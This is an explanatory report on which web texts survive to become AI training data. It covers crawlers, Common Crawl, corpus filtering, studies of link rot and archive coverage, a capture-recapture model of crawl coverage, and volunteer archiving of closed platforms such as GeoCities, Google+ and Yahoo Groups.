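# Which archives survive to become AI training data, and the economics of digital preservation

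## How a web page becomes training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model learns to do this from a very large body of text, called its training corpus, much of which comes from the public web. Whether a web page ends up in a training corpus depends on whether its owner keeps it online, whether a program finds and copies it, and whether the people who assemble the corpus choose to keep it.

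Preserving digital text is an older practice than training AI on it. Libraries, charities and companies each keep some of this text for their own reasons and at some cost, and most did not set out to supply AI developers. What they save and can afford to keep limits what later models can learn from.

### What a model learns from

Developers count training text in tokens. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes tokens as short chunks of text, often only a few characters long, such as common words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 50,257. Uncommon words usually break into several tokens, and a word can be a different token when it has a space in front of it (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar 2026, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*).

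In pre-training, the main phase of training, software feeds the model a stretch of tokens. The model assigns each token on its list a probability of coming next, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Over trillions of repetitions, the model picks up grammar, vocabulary, and basic facts about the world. A later phase uses prepared examples and human ratings to make its answers more useful. Because the software adjusts the model for every token in the corpus, the model gets more training on subjects that fill many pages than on those that fill few.

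Stoltz and colleagues write that a corpus usually has between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports the same range for Claude Opus 5. "More than 10 trillion" is the highest option on the form that both companies filled in, so the true totals could be far larger.

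### Crawlers, reading archives and bulk crawls

A crawler is a program that collects web pages automatically. It starts with a list of addresses, requests each page much as a browser would, stores the reply, and adds any new addresses linked from the page to its list. A page that no collected page links to stays off the list unless someone supplies its address. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, gives a common example. Facebook blocks the crawler of the nonprofit Common Crawl, so that crawler never finds a page linked only from Facebook.

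Site owners can also turn crawlers away, usually with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Compliance is up to whoever runs the crawler. OpenAI says its crawler, GPTBot, is designed to follow robots.txt, and Anthropic says its crawler, ClaudeBot, does so "where appropriate". Neither company intends its crawler to get past passwords, paywalls or captchas. Common Crawl also has no pages that require a login, which leaves out a lot of social media.

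Organisations run crawlers for different purposes and make different kinds of copies. A web archive keeps dated copies of pages so that people can read them later. The best-known is the Wayback Machine, which belongs to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco. It has saved pages since 1996 and passed one trillion in October 2025, according to *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025). A reader enters an address and a date and sees the page roughly as it stood then. Many pages exist in hundreds or thousands of versions, according to a Boston College law library guide, and anyone can add one by pasting an address into a form.

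Common Crawl, which the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded in 2007, serves a different purpose from the Internet Archive. In a thread on its mailing list, *commoncrawl vs archive.org etc* (Shawn, 2019), the engineer Sebastian Nagel explained that Common Crawl keeps only a page's HTML, the code that holds its text and links. Without the images and style files, the copies are of little use for browsing. Nagel added that preserving cultural heritage had not been an original aim. Common Crawl is meant for programmers and researchers who want to process billions of pages. About once a month it publishes a new crawl as a set of very large files, free to download, including a version that contains only plain text. Each crawl covers many sites but, as Baack points out, never copies any of them completely.

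A text can survive intact and still never become training data. Suppose a local history society closes its website and the Wayback Machine has every page. Anyone who knows the old address can read them. But if Common Crawl's crawler never visited while the site was up, the pages are missing from the bulk files that developers download, and someone would have to collect them from the Internet Archive and pass them on. Conversely, OpenAI's private collection probably includes pages that the public can no longer open anywhere, since the company dates its crawled material from about March 2013 to May 2026.

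### The stages in order

A web page passes through these stages on its way to a model:

1. Someone puts the text online. Letters in a drawer and conversations that nobody wrote down do not get this far.
2. The page stays up until a crawler visits. If the owner deletes it a week later, the crawl still has its copy.
3. An archive may copy it. This matters most for pages that go offline early, because the archive's copy is then the only one left, and it reaches a corpus only if someone extracts it. A page that is still live can skip this stage.
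4. The site admits crawlers, with no login in the way and no block in robots.txt.
5. A crawler fetches the page. No crawl takes everything. Common Crawl gives priority to sites that sit only a few links away from the rest of the web, and its crawl of August 2026 collected 2.14 billion pages, as Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, report.
6. The page passes the filters that developers run over crawled text.
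7. A developer adds what is left to a corpus, alongside text from other sources, and decides how much of each source to use.

Baack sorts the filters into four kinds. Language filters label the language of each page and drop pages in languages the developer does not want. Keyword lists and simple rules remove pages that contain certain words, or keep only lines that end in punctuation. Classifiers score each page by how closely it resembles text chosen as a standard of quality. Deduplication removes exact and near copies.

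EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built the widely used corpus Pile-CC this way. It extracted the text from Common Crawl's raw files and removed everything that was not in English. It then used a classifier to score how closely each page's text resembled that of pages Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times, and it set the cut-off to yield the amount of text it needed. The filter therefore favored pages similar to those that Reddit users, most of them white and male, had approved of.

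*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined 194.9 billion page captures by Common Crawl and found that 112.7 billion, or 58%, yielded at least 500 characters of clean text. The share ranged from 54.7% to 63.1% across individual crawls. The 500-character threshold is the study's own and developers apply others, but many captures evidently drop out before anyone looks at quality or language. The 58% is an average over everything Common Crawl fetched, so it doesn't show whether one community's pages fail more often than another's.

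The share of the finished corpus that comes from crawled text varies. Filtered Common Crawl text made up more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Baack reviewed 47 text models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used Common Crawl text. OpenAI and Anthropic still list Common Crawl as a source for their 2026 models.

### A worked example with invented numbers

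The table uses invented shares for two hypothetical communities, A and B, that each write 1,000 web pages. To keep the example short, it leaves out the archive stage and follows only pages that a crawler fetches live.

| Step | A: share passing | A: pages left | B: share passing | B: pages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages written | | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| Still online when the crawl runs | 0.9 | 900 | 0.7 | 700 |
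| Crawler finds and selects the page | 0.8 | 720 | 0.3 | 210 |
| Site admits the crawler | 0.9 | 648 | 0.95 | about 200 |
| Page passes the filters | 0.5 | 324 | 0.3 | about 60 |

The corpus ends up with more than five pages from A for every page from B, although the two communities wrote the same amount and B's sites are slightly more open to crawlers. No single step favours A by more than 2.7 to one, but the shares multiply across steps, so moderate gaps at several of them produce a large one.

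The same arithmetic gives some idea of where a remedy would help most. If the crawler selected B's pages as often as A's, 160 of B's pages would reach the corpus instead of 60. If the filters passed B's pages at A's rate, 100 would. If all of B's sites admitted crawlers, 63 would.

Multiplying the shares like this is valid only when each one is measured on the pages that passed the previous step. Researchers usually measure one step on their own sample, and the steps are not independent. For example, pages with many inbound links may be easier for a crawler to find and also more likely to pass a quality filter. The share of all B's pages that pass the filter would then be lower than the share of its crawled pages that pass. Page counts also don't account for length. If A's pages averaged 800 tokens and B's 400 (also invented figures), the corpus would contain nearly eleven tokens from A for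 each one from B.

Outsiders cannot yet fill in such a table for a commercial model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and under the template described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, larger developers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. As of August 2026, the Dublin research group AIAL had yet to find a provider that named the sites it crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most providers that used Common Crawl did not state which of its crawls they took. AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with 46 models that appear to lack one. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated 2 September, lists only types of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources.

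### Routes that bypass the web

Developers can also get text that was never a web page, for example by scanning books. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) presents 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library. Software converted the page images into 242 billion tokens of text, or about 246,000 per volume, but the whole collection would make up less than 2.5% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Because the volumes had to be free of copyright, most of their authors belong to earlier generations. Anthropic reports that part of the corpus for Claude Opus 5 came from physical texts it acquired.

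Developers also make agreements with the owners of collections. Anthropic reports commercial licences for text and images. OpenAI describes broader partnerships, which can include access to non-public material such as archives.

For a language that people speak far more than they write, recordings may be a better source than web pages. A project can pay speakers to talk, then record and transcribe them. The large developers disclose little work of this kind. The closest example in OpenAI's summary is data that the company and its vendors create, for instance with experienced professionals who produce samples of office work. Most of the speech that developers report was already online. For example, *Common Corpus* (2025), an open collection for training models, includes transcripts of 2,063,066 YouTube videos whose uploaders had chosen a licence that permits reuse.

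Synthetic text, written by AI models, is another source. OpenAI uses it partly to add material in languages and subjects where training data is scarce. The text added in a language this way can include nothing written by people who speak it.

### What "representing a population" can mean

People who call a corpus unrepresentative of a population may mean that it has too little text by the members, too little about them, or too little in their language. A corpus can have one of these shortages without the others, and researchers measure them differently.

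Language is the easiest to count. *UniMax* (2023), a paper on multilingual training, defines a "representation ratio":

representation ratio = (the language's share of the training text) ÷ (its native speakers' share of the world's population)

A ratio of 1 means that a language's share of the text matches its share of the world's speakers. A language with 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of the text would have a ratio of 0.25. For mT5, a multilingual model from Google, the ratios ran from about one seventh to more than 900. Large non-European languages had some of the lowest ratios. The measure counts every text as the work of native speakers of its language, which is often wrong. If a Kenyan whose first language is Swahili writes a page in English, the ratio for English rises and the ratio for Swahili, if anything, falls.

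*Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (2024) compared how well models handled English social media posts from 927 local populations. The models did consistently better on some populations than on others, even though all the posts were in English and came from the same kind of setting.

Text by a population's members is harder to count, because few pages state who wrote them. Stoltz and colleagues report that younger men wrote a disproportionate share of the text in Common Crawl, but for most groups researchers have to rely on indirect signs. *Suum Cuique* (2022), a study of how software detects taboo language, treated comments from selected Reddit forums as a community's own speech, reasoning that members had written most of them. It acknowledged that the forums do not include everyone in the community. *Data Caricatures* (2025) used a classifier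 to find likely examples of African American Language, a variety of English, in 12 corpora. Annotators trained in linguistics then checked a sample from only one of them, C4, which Google filtered from Common Crawl. They judged whether a person seemed to have written each text and whether it showed features of the variety. This check matters because outsiders and machines can both imitate a dialect.

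A model can learn many facts about a people from encyclopaedia entries and foreign news reports without being trained on any of that people's own accounts. If a community's main forum closed before any crawler reached it, the corpus would still include the encyclopaedia entry about the community but would lack the text its members wrote on the forum. If few outsiders write in the community's language, the corpus would also lack most of the text in that language.

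## How fast web pages disappear and how many are saved

A crawler can copy a page only while the page is online, so how long pages last limits what crawls can contain. Researchers measure this by requesting addresses that worked in the past. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) traces the commonly quoted page lifetimes of 44, 75 and 100 days to research from 1996 to 2003. That study, from Old Dominion University in Virginia, and another by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, use far larger samples. Both find that many pages last for years, but they differ widely on how many survive.

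### How long pages stay online

For the Pew study, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, drew about 91,000 addresses at random from one Common Crawl crawl for each year from 2013 to 2023, just under a million in total. Common Crawl had fetched every one of these pages, so all of them had certainly existed. In October and early November 2023 the researchers requested them again and found that 25% had gone. Most of the missing pages (16% of the sample) had disappeared from websites that still worked. The other 9% had gone along with the whole site. The share missing for each year was:

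| Year of crawl | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone by autumn 2023 (%) | 38 | 35 | 31 | 30 | 26 | 31 | 32 | 27 | 22 | 15 | 8 |

After only about seven months, 8% of the pages from the 2023 crawl were already missing. At that pace, nearly 80% of the 2013 pages would have disappeared by 2023, about twice the actual share. Pages evidently disappear fastest soon after they are collected, and those that survive the first few years tend to last. Age alone cannot explain why pages from 2017 have survived better than pages from 2018 and 2019. A likely reason is that Common Crawl collected a different mix of pages each year.

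Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as gone only if its domain no longer existed or its server returned one of nine error codes. They counted all other pages as accessible, including those whose servers took too long to answer and "soft 404s", which show a "not found" message even though the server reports success. They describe this as the most conservative estimate possible.

*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) measures how many dead pages a test of this kind can miss. In October 2026, Zhang requested 4,795 addresses cited in ExpertQA, a collection of expert-checked answers. By status code, 11.8% were dead. The figure rose to 16.0% when he also counted addresses where the server reported success but sent an error page, an unrelated page or a notice from a company holding the domain. An AI model labelled the pages, and cited sources are not a random sample of the web, so Pew's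 25% would not necessarily rise by the same proportion, about a third. Pew's figure is still more likely to be too low than too high.

Links on more recent pages were less likely to be broken. Chapekis and colleagues found that 5% of outgoing links on news pages from spring 2023 were dead, as were 6% of links on US government pages and 11% of references on English Wikipedia. Because a page usually has many links, the share of pages with at least one dead link was much higher, and 54% of Wikipedia pages had one in their references.

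For the Old Dominion study, Garg and colleagues assembled 27.3 million addresses that the Wayback Machine had first captured between 1996 and 2021 and requested them in June and September 2023. Only 35.3% still led to a working page. The share was about 40% for addresses first captured from 2012 onwards, whereas about 70% of the Pew pages from 2013 to 2021 were still accessible in 2023.

Some of this gap comes from how the two teams tested pages. The Old Dominion researchers required a success code after following any redirects, so they counted timeouts, refusals and broken redirects as dead. The Pew researchers counted timeouts and refusals as accessible.

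The samples also differ in how long their pages tend to last. The Pew researchers took pages of any age from a single crawl. A page that lasts ten years can appear in ten yearly crawls, while a page that lasts a month can appear in one at most, so long-lived pages make up a larger share of any single crawl than of all pages published. The Old Dominion researchers grouped pages by the year of their first capture, which is closer to when each page appeared, so their sample should include more short-lived pages.

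*Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the sample was built. The researchers took every 6,000th line of the archive's index, which lists 1.75 trillion captures, and kept the addresses that led to HTML pages. They thinned out heavily archived domains such as Yahoo and Twitter and aimed for a million addresses for each year of first capture. The early years had too few, so they added the home pages of sites already in the sample. Nearly half of the addresses from 1996 to 2000 were still alive in 2023, probably because so many were home pages. The 35.3% figure therefore depends on how the sample was balanced across years and domains. The researchers doubt that an unbiased sample of the web exists and recommend choosing openly which biases to reduce.

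### What the median lifespans mean

Garg and colleagues also estimated that the dead pages had lasted a median of 2.3 years. The median was 8.8 years for home pages and 1.3 years for the pages below them, where most sites keep their articles, posts and documents. Almost half of these deeper pages died within a year of their first capture.

In this calculation, a page's lifespan runs from its first successful capture to the first failed visit after its last successful one. If the Wayback Machine captured a page in 2010 and 2012 and the next visit, in 2023, failed, the lifespan counts as 13 years, even though the page may have disappeared in 2013. Each figure is therefore an upper limit on how long a page lasted after its first capture.

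Before calculating the medians, the researchers removed 6.4 million addresses with only one capture and 2.3 million that had never returned a working page to the archive. Many of those may have been very short-lived, in which case leaving them out makes the median longer. The calculation also excludes pages that were still alive in 2023, which makes the median shorter. The medians therefore describe 7.4 million dead pages with a usable history, not the life expectancy of a page published today.

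Leaving out pages that are still online also distorts comparisons between periods. Home pages first captured between 2012 and 2021 had a median life of 2.6 years, and the researchers take this to mean that newer pages don't last as long. But a page first captured in 2015 and dead by 2023 can have lasted eight years at most, and the calculation omits the more durable pages of its generation because they are still online. Some of the decline would therefore appear even if pages had not become less durable. The same problem probably affects the team's poster, also titled *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), which gives half-lives of 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s and six months to three years for those from 2003 to 2021.

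### How many dead pages the Wayback Machine has

Neither study counted how many dead pages survive in an archive. In April 2026 the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* supplied that count for the Pew data. Its staff looked up 5.4 million addresses in the Wayback Machine: the general sample described above, plus addresses from Pew's work on news sites, government sites and Wikipedia references. They sorted them into four groups:

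- Preserved (live and archived): 56%
- Rescued (dead but archived): 16%
- Endangered (live but not archived): 18%
- Vanished (dead and not archived): about 10%

The post's table and text show that the Wayback Machine has rescued about 60% of the dead pages, which is 16% of all the addresses. The opening summary gives a much lower figure, roughly 15% of the dead pages.

The table below shows the same post's results for other samples. Every figure is a share of all the addresses in its sample, and the vanished share is the dead share minus the rescued share.

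| Sample | Dead (%) | Rescued (%) | Vanished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, all 5.4 million addresses | 26 | 16 | about 10 |
| Pew, general web pages, 2013–2023 | 27 | 13 | 14 |
| Pew, general web pages, 2013 only | 38 | 15 | 23 |
| Outside links on *New York Times* pages from 2013 | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Old Dominion sample | 65 | 65 | 0 |

The rescue rate depends heavily on where the addresses came from. The Old Dominion sample has no vanished pages because the researchers drew all of it from the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive staff collected the *New York Times* links from their own archived copies of the newspaper's pages, and their crawler probably followed many of the same links. They warn that this makes the 2% figure too favorable.

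The Pew sample has a similar problem in its later years. Its pages came from Common Crawl, and the Wayback Machine has taken in recent Common Crawl data, so it appears to have saved nearly every dead page from the last three years of the sample. The 2013 pages are probably a better guide to how an ordinary page fares. The Wayback Machine had copies of about two in five of the dead ones, and 23% of all the 2013 pages were neither live nor archived there. Smaller web archives may have some of these, since the Internet Archive's staff checked only their own archive. However, the staff relied on status codes, so some of the pages they counted as live may be soft 404s.

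"Vanished" here means that a reader cannot find the page online or in the Wayback Machine, though a developer may still be able to get its text. Pew drew its general sample from Common Crawl files, and anyone who downloads those files still gets the pages' HTML. For an AI corpus, the serious losses are among pages that no crawler copied. These samples contain almost none of them, because the researchers drew their pages from crawls and archives or followed links on pages that a crawler had found.

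The endangered group comes closest, since those pages were not in the Wayback Machine and some will go offline before anyone archives them. The Internet Archive attributes such gaps to limited resources, pages that depend on scripts, sites that block automated visitors, logins, paywalls and late discovery. The 18% includes only addresses that were already on someone's list, so a page that nobody linked to would not appear in it.

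### Estimating what a crawler misses

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) estimates how much of the web a crawl captures by adapting a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch. If half of the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contains about half of the fish in the lake. The paper applies the same reasoning to repeated crawls, adjusting for pages that disappear between them.

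Their model treats the pages that a crawler could reach as N balls in an urn. Each crawl draws M of them at random, so its coverage is c = M/N. Between crawls, a share α of the pages survives and new pages replace the rest, so N stays the same.

Take any page from the first crawl. The chance that it still exists t periods later is α multiplied by itself t times, or α^t. If it does still exist, the later crawl picks it with probability c. The expected share of the first crawl's pages that turn up again is therefore

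overlap after t periods = c · α^t

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

log(overlap) = log(c) + t · log(α)

An archive with many crawls can compare every pair, plot the logarithm of each overlap against the time between the two crawls, and fit a line. The slope gives the survival rate. The height of the line at t = 0 gives the coverage, because two random samples of the same set of pages, taken at the same moment, would share a fraction c of their pages. No two crawls have a gap of zero, so this height has to be extrapolated.

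Paris and colleagues used 15 crawls of German university websites, made about every six months from December 2013 to December 2021. Each crawl began from roughly 150 universities and stopped after about 100 million records. A line fitted to the overlaps between crawls accounted for 95% of their variation. It gave a yearly survival rate of about 0.73, which means half of the pages are gone after 2.2 years. It also gave a coverage of 0.46, the share of live pages that each crawl captured. At these rates, about 34% of a crawl's pages should reappear in a crawl one year later, 25% after two years and 13% after four.

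The 0.46 is a share of the pages this crawler could reach from its starting points under its rules, which are only some of the pages German universities have put online. The estimate also assumes random draws, but crawlers that follow links tend to return to the same well-connected pages, which raises the overlap and makes the coverage look higher than it is. The method tracks addresses, so a page that moves counts as one death and one birth.

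The constant survival rate is the weaker assumption over long periods. On 3 August 2026, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (*RefinedGAW*, 2026) tried to download web pages that the same project had crawled in earlier years. They succeeded for 75% of the pages from June 2025 and 19% of those from February 2013. A constant annual rate of 0.73 would leave about 69% of the 2025 pages, which is close, but only 1.4% of the 2013 pages. Some of the difference may come from pages that stay on a server after the last link to them has gone, because a direct request can still reach them but a crawler cannot find them. Much of it probably arises because a minority of pages lasts far longer than the rest, as in the Pew figures. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) gets a better fit by separating a permanent core of pages from a changing remainder.

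### The chance that a page is ever captured

A page that one crawl misses may be caught by the next, if it lasts that long. The urn model gives the chance that this happens at some point in the page's life. Call that chance P. The first crawl after the page appears captures it with probability c. With probability 1 − c the crawl misses it, and the page then has to survive until the next crawl, which has probability α. There it has the same chance P as before. So

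P = c + (1 − c) · α · P

and solving for P gives

P = c / (1 − α(1 − c))

With crawls every six months, the survival rate between crawls is the square root of the yearly rate of 0.73, or about 0.854. At the German coverage of 0.46, P is 0.46 / (1 − 0.854 × 0.54), or about 85%. If each crawl covered only a tenth of the pages, P would be about 43%. The table also includes monthly crawls and an even lower coverage. Only the 0.46 is estimated from data, and the other two rows are illustrations.

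| Coverage of each crawl | Crawls every six months | Monthly crawls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 85% | 97% |
| 0.10 | 43% | 81% |
| 0.02 | 12% | 44% |

Frequent crawling helps most where coverage is low, because a page that each crawl is likely to miss needs many chances to be saved. The figures assume that every page lasts until the first crawl after it appears. If pages appear at random times between half-yearly crawls and disappear at the same steady rate, about 7% are gone before that crawl, and the 85% and 43% fall to about 79% and 40%. The loss would be greater for deeper pages if as many of them disappear within their first year as the Old Dominion study suggests.

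The formula also assumes that each crawl samples the web independently. If a crawler with a coverage of 0.10 returned to the same tenth of the web every time, it would never capture the rest, and the share captured would be 10% rather than 43%. Common Crawl gives priority to well-linked sites, so a page it misses once is probably more likely to be missed again. If all pages disappear at the same rate, the true share captured by a crawler that favors some pages lies between its coverage and the value from the formula.

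A short lifespan reduces a page's chance of capture more when crawlers seldom choose it. If a community's pages had a yearly survival rate of 0.5 instead of 0.73, their chance of capture under half-yearly crawls would fall from 85% to 74% at a coverage of 0.46. At a coverage of 0.10, it would fall from 43% to 28%, a loss of more than a third. A community whose sites are both poorly linked and short-lived would therefore be worse off than one with only one of these problems. Neither the Pew nor the Old Dominion study reports the survival of web pages by language or author, so their results do not show whether such communities are common. Pew did find large differences between languages in how often Twitter posts disappeared.

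### Stored copies and lists of addresses

Stored crawls keep copies of pages that have gone offline, so a corpus built from them does not shrink as pages disappear. Many public datasets do shrink, because their makers publish only a list of addresses with some descriptive data, usually for legal reasons, and each user has to fetch the pages or images again. Idahl and colleagues processed 26 crawls of German academic websites into 122 million distinct texts, about 314 billion tokens, but released only the addresses and their annotations. They explain that European copyright law has exceptions that allow text mining, but the conditions for passing on the collected text are much less settled. They may give named researchers temporary access to the full text for non-commercial replication studies.

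They then measured how much users of the public list can recover. They drew 10,000 web page records and 10,000 PDF records, requested the addresses on 3 August 2026, and weighted the results to represent the whole list. Only 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs could still be downloaded.

Among all the web-page records, 25% led to a missing page and 13% to a domain that no longer worked. Another 21% were on sites whose current robots.txt excluded the download. The original crawler had obeyed robots.txt, so many of these sites have presumably added the restriction since. These exclusions, which are not link rot, made up about a third of the failures, and the original crawls still contain all of that text.

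Pages that can still be downloaded have often changed. Fewer than one in ten of the web-page records produced text close to the archived version, meaning a score of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 for shared five-word sequences. Only 5% matched it exactly, though even a new date in the footer would prevent an exact match. PDFs had changed much less, and more than half of those that downloaded were identical to the archived file. A corpus rebuilt from the list would be smaller than the original, lean towards recent years, and contain newer versions of many of the recovered pages.

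Image datasets have decayed in the same way. CommonPool, which a research group released in 2023, contains 12.8 billion image addresses with captions taken from Common Crawl. The group had downloaded every image before publishing the list. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, tried to download a subset of 12.8 million in April 2025, and 21.4% failed. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, obtained 98.3 million images from a subset of 128 million, a loss of 23%. According to *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), a download running up to April 2026 fetched 76.1% of about 372 million addresses from the same family of datasets.

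The share lost hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, which suggests that most of the decay came in the first two years. This would fit the quick early losses in the Pew sample. The comparison is rough because each group used its own subset and settings, and some downloads may have failed because servers refused bulk requests rather than because the images were gone.

Datasets lose more items when each item needs several files. OBELICS is a collection of 141 million web documents that combine text with images, but it includes only the images' web addresses. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that only half of the documents could be downloaded in full by June 2024, and it discarded any document with a missing image.

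A company that downloaded CommonPool in the spring of 2023 can therefore keep using images that a newcomer with the same list of addresses cannot get. The Wayback Machine can supply only some of the missing images. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) found Wayback Machine records for only 22.7% of the million CommonPool image addresses it checked.

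## What happens to people's writing when a platform closes

Pages on the open web usually disappear one at a time, when an owner deletes a post, stops paying for a domain or redesigns a site. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (Yorulmazlar, 2026) describes a school in Tehran that moved its website to a new domain. The old address now leads to the new site, so a visitor who had never seen the earlier pages would not notice that they are gone.

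When a platform closes, its owner removes the writing of thousands or millions of people at once. The owner usually announces the date in advance, which gives archivists time to copy the site. The resulting public copy can be more complete than what years of ordinary crawling had produced.

### From announcement to deletion

The company first announces a closing date. In October 2018 Google gave users of its social network Google+ ten months' notice. Two months later it found a security bug and moved the closure up to April 2019, according to Archive Team's *Google+*. Yahoo gave users of Yahoo Groups about two months in 2019 and users of Yahoo Answers about one month in 2021. The blogging service Typepad gave about a month in 2025, though it had told a user that March that it had no plans to close the service for active users, according to heise online's *A veteran of the blogging scene*.

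Companies often let users download their own posts with an export tool, but this helps only people who hear about the closure, can still log in and act in time. The files can also be incomplete. Google's tool left out many images and only linked to copies on Google's servers, according to WS-DL's *Google+ Is Being Shuttered, Have We Preserved Enough of It?* (2019), a post by web archiving researchers at Old Dominion University. Even a complete export is saved on the user's own computer, so crawlers can't reach it unless the user publishes it again.

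When a platform is closing, volunteers copy its public pages. The best-known group is Archive Team, founded by Jason Scott. infoDOCKET's *Web Archives These Crusaders Want to Preserve Human Culture Online* (2019) reports that the group keeps a "Deathwatch" of failing websites. Its volunteers run a program called Warrior on their own computers to download pages from the closing site and send them to the group.

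Time is the main limit. Gizmodo Australia found 84 million questions on Yahoo Answers and worked out that its scripts, at more than a second per question, would need at least two and a half years to save them. It settled for a random sample and had about 5,500 when it published its article. Companies can also slow the work down. During the Yahoo Groups rescue, volunteers reported that Yahoo had banned the email addresses they were using to join groups, according to Vice's *Verizon Is Blocking Efforts to Preserve Internet History*. (Verizon owned Yahoo at the time.)

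Finally, the company cuts off access and deletes the content, though months can pass between the two. Data Horde reports that in 2020, months after Yahoo hid the Groups archives, volunteers were still receiving automatic reminder emails with attachments from the hidden files.

Archive Team sends most of what it copies to the Internet Archive, which adds much of it to the Wayback Machine. Text from a closed platform reaches a training corpus only if a bulk crawler copied it before the closure or a developer obtains the archived files.

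### How much volunteers saved

The table compares five closures with the loss of old uploads at MySpace, a social network that stayed open.

| Platform | Content lost | Notice | Size | Known to be saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCities | October 2009 | Several months | 38 million pages | At least 1 million sites |
| MySpace uploads | About 2018 | None | About 50 million songs | About 490,000 songs |
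| Google+ | April 2019 | Six months | About 3.4 billion profiles, mostly empty | 98.6% of profiles, some communities |
| Yahoo Groups | December 2019 | Two months | 5.6 million listed groups | More than 1 million groups |
| Yahoo Answers | May 2021 | One month | At least 84 million questions | An unknown share |
| Typepad | September 2025 | One month | Unknown | 579,162 legal posts, plus 3,684 blogs that moved |

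GeoCities gave anyone a free website. Its users included fathers writing about their families, children writing about Pokémon and teenage girls writing about the Backstreet Boys, according to the Los Angeles Times article *GeoCities’ time has expired, Yahoo closing the site today* (2009). Big Think's *GeoCities Archive* gives Yahoo's count of 38 million pages and the archivists' estimate of a million rescued sites. These figures can't be compared directly, because one site can have many pages. Fletcher's *Internet Atrocity! GeoCities' Demise Erases Web History* (2009) puts the number of sites at about 7 million, which would mean that archivists saved at least one in seven. This is only a rough estimate, because the two site counts come from different people.

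The Internet Archive ran special crawls of GeoCities from July to October 2009. It had no full list of pages and worked from public directories and links. In *GeoCities Special Collection 2009*, the Archive warns that it was most likely to have missed sites with few links and few visitors. Common Crawl, founded two years before GeoCities closed, also favours well-linked sites. A family's home page that nobody linked to may well be missing from both.

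Ordinary crawling can miss most of a platform, as it did with Google+. Two months before the site closed, WS-DL found that the Internet Archive had copies of about 65,000 profiles, out of more than 3 billion in Google's own list. Google+ did not block archives, but its pages loaded more posts as a reader scrolled, and most crawlers don't scroll. Hundreds of Archive Team volunteers then copied 1.56 petabytes (1.56 million gigabytes) in less than four weeks. With five days left, they expected to reach 85% of the content they had indexed, according to Archive Team's *Help archive Google+* (2019), but they ended with 98.6% of profiles.

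That percentage may overstate how much of people's writing was saved. Google had created profiles automatically for people who signed up for its other services, and only 57 of the 601 profiles that WS-DL sampled had any posts. If the missing 1.4% all had posts, about 15% of the profiles with posts would be missing. The volunteers also saved only some of the communities, where members discussed shared interests. They could not copy private posts and expected to lose parts of threads with more than 500 comments, according to TechSpot's *Google+ legacy to carry on postmortem thanks to the Internet Archive* (2019). Archive Team describes the raw files as available from the Internet Archive but marks the collection with a padlock, so developers may not be able to download them in bulk.

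MySpace lost an estimated 50 million songs by 14 million artists. It gave no notice because it had not planned a closure. According to MIT Technology Review's *Myspace has lost all the music uploaded during its first 12 years*, it blamed a server migration and had no backups. ZKM's *Platform Shutdown*, a less reliable source, reports that about 490,000 songs, or 1%, were later salvaged. The lost files were mainly music, photos and videos rather than writing, so the case is relevant here mostly because it shows that a platform can lose its users' work without closing.

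### Whose writing volunteers saved

Yahoo Groups combined mailing lists with message boards. Neighbourhoods, businesses, birdwatchers and addicts in recovery used it. Archive Team's *Yahoo! Groups* reports that the directory listed 5.6 million groups in October 2019, and that Archive Team's volunteers had found 2.75 million of them. About 1.48 million groups had public message archives, with an estimated 2.1 billion messages. Archive Team copied 1.8 billion of these messages (86%), but accounts differ on whether it had done so by October 2018 or October 2019.

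The 86% leaves out private groups and groups that the volunteers never found. The public groups they counted made up only 26% of the directory. Some communities relied on private groups much more than others. Archive Team consulted one list of transgender groups that were all private and one list of South Asian American groups that were all public. A copy of the public groups would omit every group on the transgender list.

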